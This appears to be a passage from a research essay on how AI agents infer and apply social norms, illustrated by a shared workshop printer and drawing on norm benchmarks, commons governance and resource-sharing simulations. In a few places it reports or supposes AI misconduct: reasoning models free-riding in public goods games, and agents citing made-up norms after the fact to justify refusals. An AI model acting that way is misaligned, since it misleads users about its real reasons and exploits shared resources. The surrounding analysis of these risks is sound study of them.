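The researchers ran each scene with three levels of guidance. The planner received the errand alone, the errand with a broad reminder (such as to follow traffic rules), or the errand with the specific rule (to use the crossing). They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of 1,650 trials at each level.

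Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. The most common result, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. A broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9%, and the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. Even with the specific rule, the planners reached the goal and followed the norm in only 50.6% of trials.

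Compliance varied greatly with the kind of norm. These figures average the results for the errands in each group:

| Kind of norm | Errands | No guidance | Broad reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | not interrupting, giving way, approaching someone before talking | 47% | 65% | 88% |
| Privacy and ownership | staying out of bedrooms, leaving others' belongings alone | 28% | 55% | 86% |
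| Public rules | using the crossing, queueing | 23% | 39% | 35% |
| Care of shared resources | turning off taps, returning a mop, washing a used bowl | 7% | 22% | 49% |
| Social relationships | offering an elderly person the seat | 7% | 32% | 49% |

The norms about shared resources are the closest to the workshop's. In 300 trials without guidance, the planners completed the errand over 60% of the time but never returned the mop or washed the bowl. Both norms require an action after the errand is done, and the planner decides when it has finished. A workshop agent with the same weakness would finish Jonas's print and leave the printer out of filament for the next person.

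Queueing was difficult even with guidance. The planners waited their turn in 9.3% of trials without guidance, 35.3% with a broad reminder and 32.0% when told not to cut in line. Knowing the rule isn't enough, because the planner also has to find the end of the queue and go there. In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly succeeded once it knew the norm.

A separate model sorted the failures by cause. The planner failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of all trials without guidance, and in 12.5% when it had the specific rule. But with the rule, the share of trials in which it sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are approximate, because the sorting matched a human check in only 81% of cases, but they suggest that a planner that has learned to respect a queue may still fail to collect the parcel.

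Some of the scoring is stricter than ordinary manners. When the agent looks for a drink at a friend's house, for example, any plan in which it picks something up counts as a violation, even if it has asked first. The exact rates are therefore debatable, but strict scoring doesn't explain why the same planners, scored the same way, comply so much more often once someone mentions the norm.

### What helps a planner find the norm

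Zhao and colleagues next kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied the information it received:

| Information added to the errand | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Cue written by NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene written by a person | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
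| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Retrieving norms from a collection of over 150,000 hardly helped. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have returned poor matches or the planner may have failed to use good ones. This is a reason for the workshop agent not to rely on a large library of general norms about sharing.

A description of the relevant facts worked nearly as well as the rule itself. The description for queueing included the fact that several people were already standing in an ordered line. This suggests that the planner had often learned the norm but failed to detect that it applied to the scene. Some descriptions included more than facts, though. The one for the friend's bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in, even though the door was open, which is close to stating the norm.

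The workshop agent can easily use this result. If it tells the model that three people are waiting and that a 30-hour print would delay them until Thursday afternoon, the model is more likely to apply a norm about queues than if the agent passes on only Jonas's request. The agent has to record those facts first and include them even when nobody asks for them.

NormPredictor is a small model designed to produce such cues automatically. It takes the picture and the errand and writes a short text about what matters in the scene and which norm applies. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 generated images, each paired with a two-sentence description of the scene and its norm. When they hid the picture from it and left only the errand, the planner achieved both goal and norm in 15.8% of trials, down from 46.0%. A useful norm therefore depended on details of the scene that the errand didn't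 mention.

One of the researchers read all 550 cues and judged that 67.3% stated the right norm. This figure comes closest to answering how often a generated norm is right, and it conceals wide differences:

| Errand | Cue stated the right norm | Planner then achieved both goal and norm |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an elderly person the seat | 100% | 74% |
| Staying out of a bedroom | 94% | 16% |
| Returning a mop | 86% | 40% |
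| Turning off a tap | 72% | 20% |
| Washing a used bowl | 44% | 28% |
| Queueing | 34% | 18% |

NormPredictor's training images showed the same 11 kinds of errand as the test, so its training covered every norm it was later tested on. It would probably do worse on a new kind of errand. Even a correct norm may achieve little. In the bedroom, the cue was right 94% of the time, but the planner usually failed to turn it into a plan that respected the norm and found the friend's ball.

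### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these scores compare a model's answers with an answer key, and the key is only as reliable as the agreement behind it. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) shows how weak that agreement can be. The task in its test, SNIC, is to identify which object someone means by an ambiguous request. If a table holds one clean mug and two dirty ones, someone serving coffee who asks for "the mug" presumably wants the clean one, while someone washing up more likely wants a dirty one.

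SNIC has 9,000 such scenes, built around seven norms about cleaning, cooking and serving and two conflicts between norms. The researchers tested 12 models, first with a description of the scene, then with a version in formal logic added, and finally with a list of the norms as well. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Description only | With formal logic | With logic and the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
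| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

The 12 models averaged about 45% from the description alone and 70.5% with the norms. GPT-4.1's increase to 99.6% resembles the effect of a specific rule in NormAct but is larger. It also shows why a high score with the norms supplied is not evidence that a model will do well in a gap, where nobody has supplied any. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may need less help.

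Abrams and colleagues began with 120 hand-written scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept only the 51 scenes in which the object the norm indicated won or tied for the most votes. Even in those scenes, only half of the answers named that object alone. About a third named it along with others, and 16% left it out.

Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.11 to 0.22. This measure of agreement is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most people give the same answer, so it exaggerates the disagreement here. But the vote counts alone show that the answers were far from unanimous.

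The researchers then used rules to generate the 9,000 scenes from those 51, without asking anyone about the new scenes. GPT-4.1's 99.6% therefore measures agreement with the norms that Abrams and colleagues wrote down. In the original scenes, a model that always named only the researchers' preferred object would have disagreed with half of the human answers.

Scoring norms for the workshop is difficult for the same reason. If half the members think Jonas should wait and the other half think he got there first, no norm can match what "the members" believe. Someone has to decide whether the right norm is the one most members favour, the one the regulars enforce or the one the manager would adopt. For the norm base, it is the one the manager would adopt, since she is responsible for the norm base, but a model has no information about her views.

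### Consistency and wording

An agent also has to draw conclusions from its norms. For example, N2 obliges Mira to clear the print bed, so she may clear it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models accept simple inferences like this one. GPT-4o made surprisingly many mistakes on some of them. The table gives its accuracy with a plain question, with a worked example of each kind of inference, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

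| Step | Should the model accept it? | Plain question | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must do it, so you may do it | yes | 56.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| You may not do it, so you don't have to do it | yes | 100% | 100% | 78.3% |
| You may not do it, so you must refrain | yes | 71.7% | 90.0% | 31.7% |
| You must pay your taxes, so you must pay your taxes or evade them | no | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |

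The steps in the top two rows are logically equivalent, since both mean that whatever is required is also permitted. Yet GPT-4o accepted one nearly 50 percentage points less often than the other. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help, and it made the results in the third row much worse. The step in the last row is a well-known puzzle because it is valid in standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, but most people find it absurd. Ozeki and colleagues treated it as invalid.

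Part of the problem was wording. The test expressed permission in several ways, including "you are allowed to" and "you can choose to". Given the premise that you must take care of your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you can choose to take care of it, because "can choose to" suggested that you might also choose not to. Many English speakers would do the same. The result is good evidence that the model's answer depends on which phrase the manager uses, but it only weakly suggests that the model can't reason about permission.

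With a plain question, GPT-4o also scored lower when the statements contradicted common sense (72%) than when they fitted it (94%). One such contradictory premise denied that parents must care for their children. The lower score is a concern in a workshop with odd local rules, such as the one about the screwdriver handles.

GPT-4o also had trouble with arguments that contain negations. In one invalid pattern, the premises are that Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student and that she isn't one, and the conclusion is that she needn't submit them. This doesn't follow, because another rule may require assignments from everyone else. An agent would make a similar mistake if it concluded from N3 alone that Jonas's job is forbidden. A model that accepts such arguments could fail to notice a gap in its norms.

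Other tests show similar sensitivity to how a question is presented. In SNIC, adding a logical version of the same scene raised Granite-3 2B's score by 19 points and lowered Llama-3 3B's by 22. He and colleagues had to try several prompts before their pilot worked well. They ended up telling the models who was married to whom, that nobody else was in the house and that any event missing from the story had not happened.

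Eriksson and colleagues found more stability. When they asked directly how appropriate an act was, or when they changed the response scale, every model still underestimated the differences between societies. But an agent acts on individual answers, which can change even when the overall pattern doesn't.

The workshop agent could therefore ask the same question in several ways, such as whether Jonas may start, whether he must wait and whether the people in the queue may object. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong and the agent should ask a person. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right, as with repeated sampling.

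### When to ask a person

Since asking the manager about every gap is impractical, the agent needs a rule for when to ask. A simple one compares the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking:

ask if p × C > c

Here p is the probability that the generated norm is wrong, C is the loss from acting on a wrong norm, and c is the loss from asking. Suppose members lose an average of 120 minutes of work when the agent acts on a wrong norm about long jobs, and asking takes 5 minutes of the manager's time. The agent should then ask whenever p is above 5/120, or about 4.2%.

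The difficult part is estimating p. With the same two costs, error rates from different tests lead to opposite decisions:

| Source of the error rate | p | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering questions about text stories | 1.25% | 1.5 minutes | act |
| NormPredictor stating the norm about returning a mop | 14% | 16.8 minutes | ask |
| GPT-4.1 in SNIC, from the description only | 43% | 51.6 minutes | ask |
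| NormPredictor stating the norm about queueing | 66% | 79.2 minutes | ask |

The workshop agent asks the model for a norm only when N1 to N4 don't cover a case. Those cases are likely to be unusual, because N1 to N4 already cover most familiar ones. The test with the highest score uses familiar norms in clearly written stories, so its score may be too high an estimate of p for the cases the agent asks about. A designer who used that score would let the agent act alone.

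An overall accuracy rate can hide how often a model is wrong in gap cases. Suppose a model is right about 98% of ordinary requests and 70% of gap cases, and one request in 20 falls into a gap. It is then right about 96.6% of all requests, so p, its chance of being wrong, appears to be 3.4%, just low enough for the agent to act alone. But the agent uses the model's answer only in gap cases, where p is 30% and the expected loss from acting is 36 minutes. The designer therefore has to measure p on gap cases alone.

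To do this, the agent can have the model propose a norm for each gap, then hide the proposal until the manager has made her own decision. She later compares the two. The comparison should cover what the agent would have done as well as the norm itself, because NormPredictor's correct cues about the bedroom rarely led to a good plan.

If the model makes no mistakes in 20 gap cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The manager would need about 70 cases without a mistake to be reasonably confident that p is below 4.2%. A small workshop might take years to collect that many, and it would have to start counting again if it changed the model or reworded the prompt.

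The rule also assumes that the manager is always right. If she is wrong with probability q, asking removes only part of the risk, and the agent should ask when (p − q) × C > c. But her answer is worth more if it becomes a norm for later jobs. If the agent applied a wrong norm to ten long jobs before anyone corrected it, it would waste 1,200 minutes, so asking once would be worthwhile at any p above about 0.4%.

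The harm from asking and the harm from a wrong guess, C, both depend on the situation. At 3:00 on a Sunday morning, asking may mean holding a job for six hours, which is worse than a 5-minute delay if someone needs the part at 8:00. But if the agent must decide whether a printer that smells of burning may keep running, C is so large that almost any doubt justifies waking the manager, and the agent should stop the print before it calls her.

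## How can an agent set limits on a shared resource when no rule does?

Asking the manager may not help, because she may not know how many hours of printing each member should have. If Jonas prints for 30 hours in a quiet week, nobody loses anything, but if eight members do the same, some of them can't print at all. The harm comes from the total hours, which depend on how many people want the printer that week, and nobody can know that when writing a norm base.

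Most methods for filling gaps also miss such limits. An agent that learns from sanctions sees no sanctions until the members have already overbooked the printer. By then it can't single out a culprit, because all eight members did the same thing. The norm "start a job of more than 8 hours only when nobody is waiting" doesn't limit total use either. A member who always arrived when the queue was empty could occupy the printer all week without violating the norm.

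### How communities set their own limits

Economists call a lake, a pasture or a shared printer a common-pool resource, because many people can use it and whatever one person takes, the others can't use. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of an open pasture would inevitably ruin it, an outcome he called the tragedy of the commons. Many scholars concluded that a government or a private owner had to impose limits.

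The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared that conclusion with case studies of real fisheries and irrigation systems. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish in a place and how much they could take. Ostrom hoped to identify the rules that worked best, but gave up because they differed so much from place to place. Her team recorded 112 kinds of rule for allocating a resource, including shares based on land, past use or a lottery. A limit that a language model learned from another workshop may therefore be wrong for this one.

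The successful communities were more alike in how they made and enforced their rules. Ostrom set out eight "design principles" in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the workshop.

| Principle | In the workshop |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | the agent knows who may book the printer and how many hours are available |
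| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | the limit changes with demand, and heavy users do more of the maintenance |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | members vote on the limit |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | any member can read the printer's log |
| Sanctions start low and increase | a reminder first, a ban on bookings later |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Jonas can appeal to the manager the same day |
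| Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules | the landlord doesn't overrule the members |
| Layers of rules where the resource belongs to a larger system | printer rules fit within the building's rules on electricity |

N2 already departs from one of these principles, because it blocks a member's bookings for a week after a single late clearing.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 91 later studies. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence. The review also coded 77 individual cases, and for every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. This is good evidence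 that the principles are correlated with success, but not that adopting them causes it, since a community that already cooperates well may find it easier to hold votes and monitor its members.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work, users are more likely to break rules that outsiders or powerful insiders impose. So an agent that calculates a limit should propose it to the users rather than impose it.

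### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People often object to an act that does no harm by itself by asking what would happen if everyone did it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) turns this objection into an exact procedure, called universalization. The test is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act. The literal question would wrongly rule out becoming a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Most people already feel free to become dentists, and this does no harm because most don't want to.

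The procedure has three steps:

1. Count the interested parties, the people who would do the act if they felt free to.
2. Estimate how well things would go if all of them did it, and how well if nobody did.
3. Judge the act wrong if the first outcome is worse than the second.

In their model, the chance that someone judges the act acceptable is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

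Here n is the number of interested parties, and U(n) is the total benefit if all of them act. τ sets how strongly the difference in benefit affects the judgement, and β sets how strict or lenient a person is in general. If τ is 3 and β is 0, the chance is about 0.82 when everyone acting would raise the total benefit by 0.5, and about 0.05 when it would lower the benefit by 1.

The model differs from a simple prediction of consequences because n is the number of people who *would* act, whether or not they will. To tell the two apart, Levine and colleagues needed cases in which one person's act was certain to be harmless.

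### The fishing hook

Participants read about a lake where 20 people fish on holiday. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will use it.

In the first version, nobody else wants more fish, and 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook. In the second, all 19 other people would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the lake. Only 44% of participants found John's use acceptable in this version, although it would do no more harm than in the first.

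Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that a norm already existed. The next experiment therefore kept that restraint constant and varied how many hooks the lake could support. In both versions, everyone was interested, but everyone except John had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any harm.

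These results show that some people universalize, but not that most do. In a further experiment, each participant judged six cases with different numbers of interested people. Fifty-five percent accepted John's plan every time, 18% rejected it every time, and 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish began to suffer. Levine and colleagues also excluded half of that experiment's 700 participants for failing questions about the story. Even so, universalization suits an agent whose norms leave a gap, because it produces a candidate norm even when the agent has no precedent to extend and no sanctions to observe.

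### The printer over a 168-hour week

Suppose several members each want to run one 30-hour job in the same week. The agent considers the permission "anyone may start a 30-hour job this week".

| Interested members | Hours needed | Do they fit in 168 hours? | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | yes, with 138 left | 168 hours |
| 5 | 150 | yes, with 18 left | 33.6 hours |
| 6 | 180 | no, 12 too many | 28 hours |
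| 8 | 240 | no, 72 too many | 21 hours |

The permission passes the test if five members are interested, so Jonas may print, but it fails if eight are. Universalization then rules out the old permission without choosing a new norm. An equal share of 21 hours each would be a poor replacement, though an obvious one, because nobody can finish a 30-hour print in that time. If none of the eight can split the job, the printer stands idle.

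A norm of one long job per member every two weeks works better. The eight jobs still take 240 hours, but two weeks have 336. Everyone gets a complete print, though some have to wait. Before proposing a limit, the agent should try different periods as well as different numbers of hours.

The 168 hours are also an upper bound. If short jobs take 48 hours a week, 120 remain. That is enough for four long jobs, and an equal share for eight people falls to 15 hours. The two-week norm then uses all 240 hours left over two weeks, with no time to clear the print bed between jobs. A limit calculated in a quiet month can be wrong by the next, so the agent should store the calculation with the norm and repeat it when demand changes.

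### Judgements the calculation depends on

The result depends on how the agent describes the act. Levine and colleagues point out that when John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule to universalize could be that everyone may use it, that everyone named John may, or that everyone may on 17 July. They leave open how people choose among these rules. An agent that wanted to start Jonas's print could describe it as "a 30-hour job for someone called Jonas", find only one interested party, and approve it. One safeguard is for the manager to decide in advance which facts a description may include, such as the job's length and any deadline, and to exclude names.

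The agent must also decide whom to count. Levine and colleagues' *What if everybody did that?* counts everyone who is "similarly situated". The request list shows who has asked for a long print, but some members may not have asked because they assumed the answer would be no. The agent could message the members to find out, as John does by speaking to every other person on the lake.

People who don't want to act may suffer if others do. In another experiment by Levine and colleagues, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. His business would be fine without fish. Acceptance of John using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted it too, so participants were considering the fishermen's losses as well as John's. In the workshop, members who print only short jobs are not interested parties, but the agent has to count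 their waiting time as harm.

Equal shares also ignore differences in need. Jonas may have an exhibition on Friday while someone else is printing a spare lampshade. One compromise guarantees everyone a minimum and allocates the rest by need. If each of the eight members gets 10 hours, 88 hours remain. Four members with deadlines can then have 20 more hours each, enough to finish a 30-hour print.

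In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied how groups of AI agents choose between such principles. They adapted an experiment in which people had to agree on how to distribute income before they knew their own place in the distribution. Both the human and the AI groups favoured the highest total income with a guaranteed minimum for the worst-off. But the AI groups settled on that principle much more often, and their judgements changed with the language model and with the language used to describe each agent's character.

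Universalization also assumes that everyone follows the same rule, which they may not. Suppose the limit is 21 hours and three of the eight members print for 30 anyway. They use 90 hours and the other five still expect 105, which is 27 hours too many in total. The agent would have to take time back from the three or cut the other five to 15.6 hours each, which would reward the violation. Ostrom found that users will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others do too, which is why monitoring and sanctions matter so much. The workshop is an easy case because the agent controls the printer and can refuse to start another job for someone who has used up their hours.

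The opposite problem arises when others hold back. If eight members want long prints but seven have gone on holiday, a strict reading still forbids Jonas's print, so the printer sits idle and nobody benefits. The agent can avoid this by testing a more precise permission that all eight members could safely feel free to act on, such as "anyone may use hours that nobody else has claimed by Wednesday".

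### Language models on a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models arrive at such limits themselves. It introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

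The five agents can safely take half the stock each month, which is 10 tons each when the lake holds its full 100 tons. A catch of 12 tons looks almost harmless, but if every agent takes that much, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. After another month of the same catches the lake holds only 40, and in the third month the agents empty it.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. When the researchers stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by about a fifth. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when they added a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents.

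The next experiment tested universalization. Before each catch, every agent received a note saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups survived four months longer on average. But the note included the exact sustainable amount, so the result shows only that models can use a limit they are given. In a separate test where models had to choose a catch on their own, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

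These models are now well out of date. The setup also made agreement unusually likely. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five agents run on copies of the same model. When one copy considers what would happen if everyone did as it does, it comes close to predicting what the others will do. This is less true for Jonas and seven other members, who are much less alike.

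### Working out a limit from experience

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit harder to find. The agents don't receive the rule for how fish reproduce or the formula for their rewards, so they have to infer both from what happens to them and to others.

Ten agents fish from one lake. In each round, an agent sets its fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish there are. It then eats a fixed amount. It may fine another agent, and it sees some of the others' efforts and payoffs, so it can imitate whoever is doing well. Finally, each agent proposes a norm in ordinary words, and the group votes. The winning norm is added to everyone's instructions for the next round.

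The fish reproduce according to a standard equation from fisheries research:

growth = r × fish left × (1 − fish left / capacity)

With the paper's listed capacity of 300, the fish stock grows fastest when 150 fish are left. At that level, a rich lake (r = 0.6) gains 45 fish a round, or 4.5 per agent, and a harsh one (r = 0.2) gains only 15, or 1.5 per agent. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too much or too little, unlike in GovSim, where agents could not starve. Similarly, a limit on the printer can be too loose, or so strict that the printer sits idle.

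Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition. Agents began with an altruistic motto, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. Some groups included both kinds of agent.

In the harsh lake, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started out altruistic. The smaller models collapsed early whatever their motto. But differences between models accounted for only about 6% of the variation in survival time.

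In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation and the mix of mottos for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds, whatever their motto, and fished more cautiously than the lake required. Smaller models tended to do better with a selfish motto, because altruistic groups sometimes starved while the lake was full of fish.

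Gupta and colleagues print one DeepSeek-R1 norm and one GPT-4o norm from the start of a run. In both, the agent proposes that everyone fish at full effort and claims that this will sustain the lake. By round 10 the effort level in the DeepSeek-R1 norm had fallen to 0.6, where it stayed until a small increase around round 40. The level in the GPT-4o norm fell to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only at round 30. A workshop agent that asks a model for a limit once and stores the answer would be keeping a first attempt like the full-effort proposals. By round 50, the DeepSeek-R1 norm also gave priority to two struggling agents, identified by number, so it had begun to address unequal need, but this provision would be useless to a different group.

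To find out what sustained cooperation, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design for three of the models:

| What the agents could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| vote on a norm, but not learn from others | 27.1 rounds |
| learn from others, but not vote | 17.6 rounds |
| neither | 16.2 rounds |

Voting accounted for most of the difference. Groups that started out selfish and could only vote averaged 38.2 rounds. They sometimes did better than groups with the full design, probably because imitation in the full design spread the habits of whoever was overfishing successfully at the time. This fits Ostrom's principle that users should help make the rules. But with voting alone, GPT-4o averaged only 16.7 rounds, against 32.3 for the other two models, so voting isn't enough when a group keeps proposing poor norms.

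The evidence on sanctions is weaker. In simulations with simple programmed agents, cooperation declined faster once the researchers switched off punishment. But the simulations' parameters let agents punish others without losing anything themselves, whereas real users have to spend time and goodwill to enforce a rule.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, succeeded in the fishing game, but reasoning may not always help agents cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025), which Gupta and colleagues cite, reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. The incentives in the two games differ, since overfishing eventually hurts the person who does it, while a free-rider can keep benefiting as long as others contribute. A model that manages a lake well may therefore not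 volunteer to clean the printer in a shared workshop. More recent work, such as *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), examines whether agents can also change their institutions as a resource runs out.

### Noticing that there is a limit

All of these agents were told that they shared a resource. GovSim's instructions explained how the resource grows, and Gupta and colleagues told each agent in every prompt that it fished from a shared lake and that the community had a policy. The agents therefore didn't have to notice that a limit was needed before working out what it should be.

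An agent that could manage a lake for 50 rounds might still start Jonas's job without considering the other seven members. Similarly, NormAct's planners never returned a mop without a reminder. NormGym's allocation norms don't test for this either, because agents there can see others being sanctioned for breaking the norms, but when a week is overbooked there is no violation to observe.

A fair test would give an agent several weeks of ordinary print requests without mentioning scarcity, then record whether it checks total demand before accepting a sixth 30-hour job. The workshop needn't wait for such a test. A few lines of software can add up the hours on the request list and alert the agent when they approach the 168 in a week. The agent would still have to work out what a fair share is, but the alert would make it consider the question before it starts the printer.

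## What goes wrong when a generated norm is offered as a justification?

Once the agent has a limit on long jobs, it will sometimes use it to turn people down. When Jonas asks why he can't print, the agent may cite a norm that a language model wrote a few seconds earlier. If he mistakes it for one of the workshop's rules, he will probably accept the answer and may repeat it to the next member who wants a long print.

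### Explaining an act and justifying it

An explanation gives the cause of an act, while a justification is a reason offered to show that the act was right. Suppose the agent refuses a job because a faulty sensor reports that the print bed is occupied. The fault explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. If three people are waiting, their wait might be a justification, but it didn't cause the refusal, because the agent would have refused the job even if no one had been waiting.

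The same reason can both explain an action and justify it. If the agent held Jonas's job because three people were waiting, the queue caused the delay and may also be a good reason for it. When Jonas asks why, he usually assumes the agent acted on the reason it gives him, and he plans accordingly. If the queue was the reason, he can come back when it is empty.

A norm cited to justify an action to someone must be in force, cover that person's case, and be one the agent actually acted on. A generated norm can sound right without meeting all three conditions.

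### A robot that answers from its own norms

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that answers "why" questions using the norms that determined its plan. In the example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It must not leave the store with anything it hasn't bought, and it must leave with as many items as possible. The ban on stealing has absolute priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a theft.

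The program compares plans by counting the items that break each rule. For the shopping trip, the counts are:

| Plan | Unpaid items taken | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

It compares plans by thefts first, and by items left behind only to break ties. The two plans that buy one item tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses.

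When someone asks why the robot did something, the program first checks whether the robot did it. If asked why it bought nothing, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have done anything else. If so, it constructs an alternative plan and compares the two plans' rule violations. If asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but would have broken more important rules. When questioned further, it names the theft of the glasses. If asked why it bought the glasses, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules.

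That last kind of answer would be useful in the workshop. Suppose the program ran the printer under N1 to N4 and had held Jonas's job. Neither holding the job nor starting it breaks a norm, so the two plans tie. If asked why it held the job, the program would have to reply that it could have started the job without breaking a more important rule. Jonas would learn that his request falls into a gap in the norms.

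Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the program knows what each action will do and has followed its best plan. Under those assumptions, it can't cite a norm that played no part in the plan. But if someone added a generated norm to its rules, the program's answers would not distinguish that norm from the others.

In the user study, 89 people read five transcripts of conversations with the robot. Some read its full answers. Others read vague answers, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without naming them. The rest read answers with almost raw logical formulas inserted into the sentences. People who read the full answers found the robot easier to understand and had a better sense of how it makes decisions than the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the people who read the formulas did.

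The difference in trust between the full and the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues count their hypothesis of a difference as confirmed. A larger study might have found a difference. But the result doesn't rule out that people trust a robot that merely mentions "more important rules" about as much as one that names them, and an agent can mention such rules when none exist.

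### How much a reason can repair

A justification can restore trust even among people who think the act was wrong. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, about robots that have to violate one norm to uphold another. Justifications, which told people what norms and values the act upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice. Those people still blamed the robot for the violation, but they gave it credit for being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

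This credit is reasonable if the agent weighed the norms it cites when it made the decision. Jonas might disagree with the agent putting three short jobs ahead of his and still conclude that it pays attention to the queue. If a model made up that reason afterwards, he now has a false belief about how the agent will treat his next request.

Listeners often can't tell the difference. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined a call for help halfway through. Half the players were told only "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from about 8 to 4.3 without the reason and 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the reason and 7.9 with it.

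The robot was helping someone, but the players couldn't see that. They would have had the same experience if it had been idle, so a false reason would presumably have restored their trust just as well. The study is small, and part of the effect may come from the curtness of "I'm busy."

Giving a reason can also shift blame away from the agent. *REX* (2024) tested robots that dealt with problems on their own initiative and then explained what they had done. One participant wrote that the explanation showed the action was deliberate and justified, and added, "Clearly, the fault was not on the robot."

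People don't accept every reason. In earlier experiments, a robot offered people a cookie together with $2 and justified the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, considers this story implausible for a robot. As its title indicates, plausible explanations reduce the bad intentions and risks that people imagine behind an overly generous offer. But rejecting implausible reasons is a weak defence against a language model. Its training data contains many real rules about shared equipment, so a rule it invents about the printer will usually sound plausible.

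### A policy that nobody adopted

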